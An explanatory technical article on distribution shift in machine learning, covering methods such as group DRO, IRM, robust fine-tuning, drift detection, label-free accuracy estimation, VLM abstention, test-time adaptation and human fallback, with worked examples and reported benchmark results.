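Group DRO needs a group label for every training example, so someone has to suspect the spurious feature in advance. Some newer methods don't need these labels. In Rubinstein and colleagues' comparison on Waterbirds, CoBalT, which discovers visual concepts automatically, had a worst-group accuracy of 90.6%, against 89.9% for group DRO.

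Rubinstein and colleagues also tried removing the background at test time, without any new training. This raised a CLIP model's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 83.6% to 96.0%, but they had used the correct answer to pick which cut-out to classify. When the system picked the cut-out without the correct answer, accuracy reached only 86.8%, and on another dataset it fell below that of the unaltered model.

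### Invariant risk minimisation

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) is designed to find the spurious feature automatically by comparing several training domains. It optimises for an image representation that makes the same final classifier best in every domain.

Suppose the background is right 95% of the time in photographs from one country and 85% in those from another, while the shape is right 90% of the time in both. The best final classifier weights each feature by the logarithm of its odds of being right:

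| Feature | First country | Second country |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | ln(90/10) = 2.20 | ln(90/10) = 2.20 |
| Background | ln(95/5) = 2.94 | ln(85/15) = 1.73 |

The best weight for the background differs between the countries, so no single classifier that uses both features is best in both. If the representation leaves out the background, the same classifier is best everywhere. The usual version of IRM approximates this by minimising

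sum over domains of [loss + λ × (slope of the loss)²]

The slope measures how fast the loss in that domain would change if all the model's outputs were scaled up or down. It is zero when no rescaling would help. λ sets how much the slope counts relative to accuracy.

IRM assumes that the spurious feature's relationship to the label varies between the training domains, while that of the useful features stays the same. If the background predicted the label correctly 95% of the time in both countries, IRM could not distinguish it from a reliable feature. Memorisation is also a problem, because a network that fits every training example almost perfectly has a slope near zero in every domain, whatever features it uses.

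*Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) quotes a 2021 theoretical paper as concluding that IRM and its alternatives "fundamentally do not improve over standard ERM" (empirical risk minimisation, which is ordinary training).

### DomainBed and later comparisons

IRM is one of many methods for domain generalisation, which means training on several domains in the hope of doing well on a new one. By 2020 researchers had published dozens of them, often tested in different ways. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed to compare nine methods, including ordinary training, under the same conditions. They used seven image datasets, hid one domain at a time for testing and trained 45,900 networks in all. These are the average accuracies on the hidden domains for five of the methods:

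| Method | Settings chosen using the training domains | Settings chosen using the hidden domain |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 67.0% | 68.9% |
| IRM | 66.0% | 69.2% |
| Group DRO | 65.5% | 68.4% |
| CORAL | 67.2% | 69.1% |
| MMD | 66.8% | 69.4% |

CORAL and MMD try to make a network's internal features statistically similar across domains. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared methods, none beat ordinary training by more than one point on average. Many earlier papers had used a weak baseline, which Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz improved with a larger network, strong augmentation and careful tuning.

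The second column shows how much the results depend on how the settings are chosen, but it is not a fair estimate of performance in use, because a developer would not have labelled images from the new domain. On Colored MNIST, where the colour of the digits is a misleading clue, IRM scored 70.2% and ordinary training 58.5% when the settings were chosen using the hidden domain, but 51.8% and 52.0% when they were chosen using the training domains. Colour still predicts the answer in validation data from the training domains, so choosing the model that is most accurate on that data favours one that uses colour. On the other six datasets, IRM was about 2 points worse than ordinary training even when the settings were chosen using the hidden domain.

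These averages are consistent with the large gains from group DRO on Waterbirds. In Waterbirds, the researchers knew which feature was spurious and had examples of every combination of bird type and background, whereas a hidden DomainBed domain may differ in ways that the training domains don't reveal. Most DomainBed datasets also lack a single dominant spurious feature for a special method to remove.

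Results from 2025 and 2026 have not clearly overturned DomainBed's finding:

- *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* calls the strength of ordinary training a "persistent puzzle". It quotes a 2025 paper reporting that ERM++, a better-tuned version of ordinary training, beat all the recent specialised methods on DomainBed.
- *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) calls the original result pivotal and extends the same kind of test to models that combine several types of input.
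- *Domain Generalization via Text-Anchored Information Bottleneck* (2026) is more optimistic. It uses text to guide the training of an image model, and reports that this was the only method to stay clearly ahead of training just the last layer on every network tested. It also reports that rival methods did worse outside the set-up they were designed for. The comparison comes from the method's own developers, and earlier methods looked good in such comparisons too.

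### Fine-tuning without losing robustness

Many developers now start with a large pretrained model such as CLIP and fine-tune it on their own labelled data. This usually raises accuracy on similar data but can reduce it on other data. *Calibrating Multi-modal Representations* (You, Min and colleagues, 2024) observes that the tuned models tend to become highly specialised.

One reason is that the fine-tuning dataset is narrower than the original training data and may reintroduce spurious features. If a hospital's scans contain ink marks, fine-tuning can teach the model to rely on the marks.

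Fine-tuning can also distort features that were already good. Take a tiny network whose output is

v × (w₁x₁ + w₂x₂)

where x₁ is a feature of familiar images and x₂ is one that appears only in unfamiliar images. The correct output is 2 when either feature equals 1 and the other is 0. Pretraining has set w₁ and w₂ to 1, and the new last layer starts at v = 0.5. The fine-tuning data contain only familiar images.

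If the developer trains all the weights at once, v and w₁ rise together until their product is 2, at about v = 1.29 and w₁ = 1.55. The familiar output is then correct, but w₂ is still 1, so the unfamiliar output is only 1.29. If the developer trains only the last layer first, v rises to 2 while both feature weights stay at 1. Both outputs are then correct, and further training has no error left to reduce.

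Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, compared ways of fine-tuning pretrained models on ten datasets with shifts. On familiar data, full fine-tuning was about 2 points more accurate than training only the last layer, but on shifted data it was 7 points less accurate. Training the last layer first and then the whole network beat ordinary fine-tuning by about 1 point on familiar data and 10 on shifted data.

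The method works only if the pretrained features suit the new task, and the last layer can pick up spurious features by itself. In *From What to How*, Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025) found that CLIP was less affected by a dataset's spurious features when it classified images using written prompts than when they trained a simple classifier on its image vectors. In a test on skin lesions, one such classifier relied on background features, and correcting this made it measurably more robust.

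Another method is to average the parameters of the model before and after fine-tuning:

θ_average = (1 − α) × θ_old + α × θ_new

θ stands for all the parameters, and α is between 0 (the old model) and 1 (the new one). With α = 0.5, a parameter that was 0.2 before fine-tuning and 0.6 afterwards becomes 0.4. The result is a single network, so running it takes no more computing than running either original. Averaging two separately trained networks usually produces a useless one, but it can work here because the new model started from the old one and remains close to it.

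Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, applied this to CLIP. On five shifted versions of ImageNet, accuracy was 4 to 6 percentage points higher than with earlier methods, and accuracy on ImageNet itself rose by 1.6 points. On six other shifts, the gains ranged from 2 to 23 points.

Averaging helps most when the old model already does the task fairly well under the new conditions. If CLIP did very poorly on a certain kind of scan, mixing its old parameters back in would probably lower accuracy. The best α also depends on the shift, and finding it requires labelled examples from the new setting. Wortsman and colleagues suggest 0.5 for developers who have none.

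## Can a deployed system notice a shift and adapt to it?

Software can often detect that a model's inputs have changed, but without labels it can't establish whether the model is making more mistakes. Adjusting a model during use can recover part of the lost accuracy under some shifts, but it can also ruin the model.

Monitoring involves three separate questions:

- Have the inputs changed?
- Does the change affect the model's outputs?
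- Is the model now wrong more often?

A model's inputs, outputs and error rate can change separately. If a hospital's new scanner prints a logo in the corner of every scan, the inputs change, but a diagnostic model may give the same outputs as before. If the scanner makes every image slightly darker, the model's probabilities may move a little without changing any diagnosis. If the hospital revises its criterion for calling a scan abnormal, the inputs and outputs stay the same, but more of the outputs are wrong.

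### Testing whether the inputs have changed

According to *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018), machine-learning systems "tend to fail silently" when they receive unexpected inputs. One remedy is a two-sample test, which checks whether a set of recent inputs could plausibly come from the same distribution as a set of reference inputs.

A common measure for this is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, define as a largest difference between averages. A monitor could compare the average brightness of the two sets, but it would then miss a change in sharpness. MMD considers a whole class of smooth functions of the image and takes the one whose average differs most between the sets. For a suitable class, this has a simple formula:

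MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y)

Here x and x′ are two reference images, y and y′ are two recent ones, and k measures how similar two images are, from near 0 for very different images to 1 for identical ones. Suppose the average similarity is 0.60 within each set but 0.50 between a reference image and a recent one. MMD² is then 0.60 + 0.60 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.20. If nothing had changed, a reference image and a recent one would be about as similar as two images from the same set, and MMD² would be close to zero.

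Some difference will appear by chance, so the monitor needs a threshold. It can pool the two sets, split the pool at random 999 times and recalculate MMD² each time. If 19 of the random splits give a value at least as large as the original value, the p-value is (1 + 19)/(1 + 999), or 2%. A monitor that raises an alarm whenever the p-value is below 5% will do so in about one check in 20 when nothing has changed. With daily checks, that is about 18 false alarms a year.

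Comparing images pixel by pixel is difficult because each image has many pixels, so developers usually convert each image into a shorter list of numbers first. Rabanser and colleagues found that an already trained classifier worked best for this step across the shifts they tried.

A statistical test may need many images to detect even a large change. In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) took recent chest X-rays from a hospital group in Ontario and replaced a growing share of them, up to half, with X-rays of men. With 500 images in each set, the p-value never fell below 10%. With 4,000, it fell below 5% once they had replaced 40% of the images. A small clinic might take months to collect 4,000 X-rays.

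The test was also more sensitive to increases in some patient groups than in others. With 4,000 images, it detected the change when X-rays of patients aged 18 to 35 replaced 5% of the sample, but X-rays of patients over 65 had to replace 30%. This is partly because the younger group made up only 6% of patients, so the replacement nearly doubled its share, to about 11%. The older group made up 62%, and its share rose only to about 73%. Group size can't be the whole explanation, because the test detected extra inpatients more easily than extra outpatients, even though inpatients were the larger group.

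### Drift without a fall in performance

Kore and colleagues also studied a natural shift, the arrival of COVID-19 in March 2020. They used 239,235 X-rays from 2016 to 2020 and a model that checked for 14 findings, such as pneumonia. A test that combined the images with the model's outputs detected the first wave after a delay. The model's average AUC over the 14 findings stayed about the same.

The stable AUC doesn't prove that the model was safe to use. COVID-19 was not one of the 14 findings, so failing to identify it could not directly lower the score. In an average, a gain on one finding can also offset a loss on another, and in a separate experiment with artificial shifts, scores for individual findings changed more than the averages did. A program had extracted the labels from radiologists' reports, so the labels could also have become less accurate if the pandemic changed how radiologists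 wrote.

A drift alarm can be useful even when measured performance is stable. Kore and colleagues describe a hospital that checks its model every month on 90 men and 10 women, because 90% of its patients are men. If the mix of patients reverses and the hospital keeps the same sample, the check will overstate the accuracy of a model that does worse on women. With an alarm that detects changes in the inputs, the hospital would know to choose a new sample.

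### Alarms for harmless changes

*Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* (Badea, Rotaru and colleagues, October 2026) tested monitors on changes that could not affect a model's answers, using two public chest X-ray classifiers. Each classifier converts an image into 1,024 numbers, called its representation, and a final layer combines these into 18 outputs, most of them for particular findings.

Changes to the representation can cancel out in the final layer. For example, if the output is 2h₁ + h₂ and the representation (h₁, h₂) moves from (1, 1) to (2, −1), the output is still 3. Badea and colleagues added such changes to both models, in three sizes, and confirmed that all 18 outputs stayed the same to 13 decimal places. They then ran one MMD test on a compressed version of the representation and another on the outputs for five findings.

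They also altered the X-rays themselves in 30 ways, using ten kinds of change at three strengths, including brightness, noise, blur, rotation and a mask over the centre. The alarm rates were:

| Change | Monitoring the representation | Monitoring the outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Six changes that left every output the same | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| 30 image alterations, on two models | 97% | 52% |
| No change | 3–7% | 3–7% |

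The researchers made the six harmless changes directly to the models' internal numbers, without altering any X-ray. This proves that a harmless change can set off an alarm, but not how often that happens in a hospital. The altered X-rays provide some evidence on how often. In a typical case, about 87% of the change in the representation, measured by its squared size, had no effect on the five outputs. The remaining 13% was about 26 times the share expected from a change in a random direction, so the alterations tended to affect the features that the models used.

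Some of the alterations did little harm, so the 52% alarm rate for the outputs is not a simple measure of failure either. Badea and colleagues measured harm with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 if the finding is present, 0 if not). They checked how well each monitor's signal predicted the rise in this score for a kind of alteration it had not been fitted to. The shift in the average predicted probability predicted it most accurately, with an average error of 0.007, compared with 0.015 for always guessing the average rise. Neither measure of the representation beat that guess.

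The ranking reversed when the harm was a loss in AUC. MMD on the representation predicted this loss best, while the shift in average probability did worse than guessing. A developer therefore has to decide which errors matter before choosing a monitor.

Badea and colleagues note that their 30 alterations are artificial and may not resemble the differences between real hospitals. They also report that both models missed the AUC of 0.75 they had required in advance, scoring 0.733 and 0.714. The researchers had no plan for this, so they kept the models and limited their claims to what the monitors measure. The result for harmless changes follows from algebra and doesn't depend on how good the model is, but the ranking of the monitors might.

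A follow-up with two other networks, which scored 0.765 and 0.772, gave the same result for harmless changes but also revealed the opposite error. When the researchers made six changes that did shift the outputs, monitoring the representation missed all six, while monitoring the outputs caught the four larger ones. A developer who wants to catch both kinds of change therefore needs both monitors, because monitoring the representation is not just a more cautious version of monitoring the outputs.

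### Estimating accuracy without labels

A classifier usually gives a probability for its top answer, called its confidence. If the classifier is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right, so its average confidence equals its accuracy. Developers can improve calibration by dividing the model's raw scores by a constant, chosen so that confidence matches accuracy on labelled validation data. This changes the probabilities but not the top answers.

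Calibration often fails under shift, so average confidence can be a poor estimate of accuracy. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proposed a method called average thresholded confidence (ATC) that uses confidence differently:

1. Measure the model's accuracy on labelled data from familiar conditions.
2. Find the confidence threshold that the same share of those examples exceeds.
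3. Estimate accuracy in new conditions as the share of unlabelled examples above that threshold.

Suppose a model classifies ten familiar images, gets eight right, and gives these confidences:

99%, 98%, 97%, 95%, 93%, 90%, 85%, 80%, 70%, 55%

A threshold of 75% puts eight images above it, which matches the accuracy of 80%. The eight images above the threshold need not be the eight that the model got right. On ten new images, the confidences are:

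97%, 93%, 88%, 82%, 78%, 74%, 69%, 66%, 60%, 51%

Five of the ten images have confidence above 75%, so the estimated accuracy is 50%. Using the average confidence as the estimate would give 76%. In practice a developer would use hundreds or thousands of images.

Garg and colleagues compared estimates with true accuracy on many datasets. These are the average errors in percentage points:

| Shift | Average confidence | Average confidence, calibrated | ATC, calibrated |
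|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 18.1 | 6.0 | 2.2 |
| ImageNet, corruptions | 24.6 | 8.5 | 2.5 |
| Satellite images from WILDS | 33.5 | 12.8 | 2.7 |
| Living things, new subgroups | 35.7 | 26.1 | 14.5 |
| Objects, new subgroups | 41.7 | 29.9 | 20.1 |

In the last two rows, the test images belong to the same broad classes as the training images but to different subgroups, as when a classifier trained to recognise dogs is shown unfamiliar breeds. ATC still did better than average confidence, but an estimate that is wrong by 14 to 20 points would be of little use to a hospital. Calibrating the model on familiar data (middle column) reduced the errors in every row but still left errors of 26 and 30 points for the new subgroups.

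No method of this kind can work for every shift. If a hospital revises its criterion for an abnormal scan, the model's confidences stay the same, so the estimate stays the same too, no matter how many answers have become wrong.

Garg and colleagues prove that perfect knowledge of the training distribution and of the new inputs is not enough to determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on those inputs. Some assumption about the shift must also determine P(Y|X), the probability of each label given a new input. Assuming either covariate shift or label shift is enough, but the two assumptions can give different accuracy estimates for the same images.

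Suppose half of a hospital's patients are ill, and that 90% of the ill patients' scans and 30% of the healthy patients' scans look cloudy. A model that labels cloudy scans as ill and clear scans as healthy is right 80% of the time. Later, the share of cloudy scans rises from 60% to 75%. Under label shift, three quarters of the patients must now be ill, and the model's accuracy rises to 85%. Under covariate shift, a cloudy scan is as likely to mean illness as before, and accuracy falls to 78%. The unlabelled scans can't show which shift occurred, but a sample of confirmed diagnoses could.

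### Letting the model abstain

A model can also decline to answer when an input is unfamiliar. Wang and Nalisnick (2026), in *Are Vision Language Models Robust to Classic Uncertainty Challenges?*, found that simply telling VLMs to abstain when unsure worked well on everyday images but not on some specialised ones. The detailed results come from the study's preprint, *Are vision language models robust to uncertain inputs?* (2025).

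In one test, the models had to sort everyday photographs into ten categories, such as cats and cars, and 1,200 of the 3,000 photographs fitted none of them. In another, they had to call a heart trace (ECG) normal or abnormal, and 500 of the 1,500 images were just random lines. The instructions told the models to answer "unknown" when nothing fitted. These percentages follow from the published precision and recall:

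| Model | Photographs: misfits rejected | Photographs: valid images rejected | ECGs: random lines rejected | ECGs: valid traces rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 97% | 2% | 100% | 89% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 99% | 2% | 100% | 76% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 97% | 1% | 97% | 5% |
| Qwen2 7B | 76% | 2% | 99% | Under 1% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 72% | Under 1% | 31% | 7% |

GPT-4o-mini rejected every set of random lines, but only because it rejected nearly everything. A hospital that checked only whether the model caught bad inputs would have given it a perfect score. The largest Qwen model also did much worse on ECGs than two smaller ones.

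Wang and Nalisnick also gave the models noisy and blurred photographs. Allowing the models to answer "unknown" greatly raised their accuracy on the images they did classify, and they abstained more often as the noise or blur increased. This option helped only slightly on 5,000 galaxy images that volunteers had labelled by shape. The models were less accurate on galaxies that the volunteers disagreed about, but they did not abstain in a way that avoided these errors.

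The study offers a way to predict this problem without labels. The researchers had a model describe the same image 20 times, with some randomness, and calculated

Caption diversity = 1 − average similarity between pairs of captions

Adding noise to everyday photographs made their captions more varied, and captions were also more varied for the images that a model refused to classify. For galaxies, caption diversity stayed flat no matter how much the volunteers disagreed. A developer who finds that caption diversity is also flat for images from a new field should not rely on the model to abstain.

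These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and later work on galaxies has had mixed results. *Do Vision-Language Models See Dwarf Galaxies the Way We Do?* (2026) reports that VLMs did well on clear cases, but that neither their stated confidence nor the consistency of their repeated answers gave well-calibrated scores. *A General-Purpose VLM Can Teach an Astronomy Foundation Model to Better Recognize* (2026) instead measured confidence from the models' internal scores for each answer option, and found that higher confidence went with higher accuracy for most models.

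The two findings are compatible. Answers given with 90% confidence might be right only 60% of the time, which is poor calibration, but the confidence is still informative if answers given with 50% confidence are right even less often. Such scores can help to choose which images a person should label, as the second study proposes, but they would not justify accepting every answer above 90% without a check.

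### Test-time adaptation

Test-time adaptation adjusts a model on the unlabelled inputs it receives during use. It differs from retrieval and continued training, which rely on new documents or a new training set. One common approach is to make the model's predictions more decisive by lowering their entropy:

Entropy = −sum over classes of (p × ln p)

where p is the probability the model gives to each class. With two classes, probabilities of 50% and 50% have an entropy of 0.69, while 90% and 10% have an entropy of 0.33. Confident predictions tend to be right more often, so adjustments that lower entropy may also raise accuracy. But a model can reach the lowest possible entropy by giving the same answer to every image with complete confidence. If early adjustments reinforce wrong answers, later ones can make the errors worse until the model is useless.

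Another approach updates the network's normalisation layers, which put internal signals on a standard scale:

Normalised signal = scale × (signal − mean) / standard deviation + offset

Suppose a signal has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20 in daytime images, but a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2 at night. Ignoring the learned scale and offset, normalization turns a fairly strong daytime signal of 120 into +1. The equivalent night signal of 12 becomes −4.4 with the daytime statistics, which may be outside the range later layers were trained on. It becomes +1 again if the statistics are recalculated from night images. Recalculating can go wrong if the recent images are unusual in content as well as lighting. In a traffic jam, for instance, the new averages would partly reflect the large number of cars. The transformer version of CLIP calculates these statistics separately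 for each image, so developers adapt the scale and offset instead, often by lowering the entropy of the model's predictions.

In June 2026, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?*, compared more than 20 methods using the same CLIP model and the same code. They tested natural shifts (ImageNetV2, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch), ten datasets of other categories such as aircraft and flowers, and ImageNet-C. The best method for each type of test was different:

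| Method | What it changes or stores | Natural shifts | Other categories | Corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP without adaptation | Nothing | 57.2% | 63.8% | 25.5% |
| TPS | A small adjustment to each class's text vector | 63.0% | 65.2% | 27.4% |
| OnZeta | A running estimate of how common each class is | 59.9% | 69.4% | 29.4% |
| DeYO | Normalisation layers | 57.9% | 64.3% | 35.0% |

Even after the largest gain, 9.5 points on corrupted images, accuracy was far below the 66.7% that unadapted CLIP scored on ordinary ImageNet. On natural shifts, some of TPS's gain was a general improvement. It also raised accuracy on ordinary ImageNet, to 70.3%, so the gap between ordinary and shifted accuracy shrank only from 9.5 points to 7.3. These figures are for the best of many methods on each test. A developer who doesn't know which shift is coming may choose a worse method, and two of the methods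 cut accuracy on corrupted images to about 4%.

The methods gained more from how they used the test images than from how much they adjusted the model. TPT, a well-known method, makes many altered copies of an image, such as random crops, and keeps those with the most confident predictions. It then adjusts CLIP's text prompt to lower the entropy of their average prediction. In one test, raising the number of adjustments per image from 1 to 20 increased accuracy from 52.0% to 56.1% but took 15 times as long. With a single adjustment, using more copies added 3.8 points, and keeping only the confident ones added about 3. ZERO, which makes similar copies and takes a vote among the confident predictions without adjusting anything, scored 60.9% on natural shifts, slightly above TPT's 59.9%.

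TPT normally resets the model after each image. When Huang and colleagues let the adjustments accumulate instead, accuracy was good for the first 500 images, dropped below 10% within the next few groups of 500, and ended at around 3%. Resetting the model regularly limits the damage. Methods that store information about earlier images without changing the parameters avoid this problem, though poor stored information can still cause errors.

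Adaptation can also interfere with monitoring. If a method makes a model more confident, a threshold set beforehand for ATC or abstention no longer means the same thing. The adapted model could appear more accurate because its confidence has risen, even as its accuracy falls. It is safer to keep an unadapted copy running for comparison and to check both on a small labelled sample.

### Operating limits and human fallback

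Operating limits confine a system to conditions in which its developer has shown that it works, such as certain roads, weather or scanner models. Some limits can be enforced without detecting a shift. A hospital can read the scanner model from the image file, and a robotaxi company can block roads on a map, as Waymo did where flooding was likely. A limit on fog is harder to enforce because something has to measure visibility, which Tesla's degradation detection is meant to do. If the measurement relies on the same cameras as the driving system, fog can disable both the system and its safeguard.

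Limits also cover only the conditions that someone thought of in advance. A two-sample test can detect a change that nobody anticipated, but it needs a batch of inputs, so it can't protect the first patients scanned under the new conditions. An MMD test on 200 X-rays might give a hospital reason to investigate a scanner. Deciding whether to trust the model on the next patient requires a judgement about a single scan, such as a confidence score or an abstention.

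When the representation has changed but the outputs have not, Badea and colleagues recommend checking the scanner settings, the image processing and the source of the data. They recommend bringing in human review, recalibrating the model or going back to an earlier version only with further evidence, such as changed outputs or lower accuracy on confirmed diagnoses, or under a rule set in advance. Waiting for further evidence avoids withdrawing a useful model over a harmless change, but confirmed diagnoses may take weeks to arrive. Where a mistake could kill someone within seconds, a developer may have to accept more false alarms.

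Handing control to a person takes time. A car on a motorway travels about 30 metres a second, so if a driver needs six seconds to look up, understand the situation and take over, the car will cover 180 metres. In fog that limits visibility to 100 metres, a warning triggered by losing sight of the car ahead would come too late. The system would have to slow down as visibility falls, without waiting for the driver.

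Hospitals usually have more time, but their staff can review only a limited number of cases. If a department scans 1,000 patients a day and has staff to review 100 of the scans individually, the model can refer at most one in ten. With GPT-4o-mini's 89% rejection rate for valid ECGs, people would have to do almost all the work.

People may also check a model less carefully as they get used to it. In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) simulated monitoring of two commercial chest X-ray tools at two British hospital trusts. Four readers at each trust accepted or rejected the tools' findings in ten sessions over three months. The readers' agreement with the tools stayed stable at one trust but rose at the other, which the researchers interpret as a possible sign of automation bias, or excessive trust in a machine's answers.

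Improvements in the tools are unlikely to explain the increased agreement, because the cases were a random sample and the tools did not change. But the readers may have learned how the tools define each finding, in which case agreeing more often could be reasonable. The study did not measure whether the accepted answers were right. A hospital could distinguish such learning from over-reliance by having readers interpret some scans before they see the tool's answer, and by occasionally including cases where the tool is known to be wrong.
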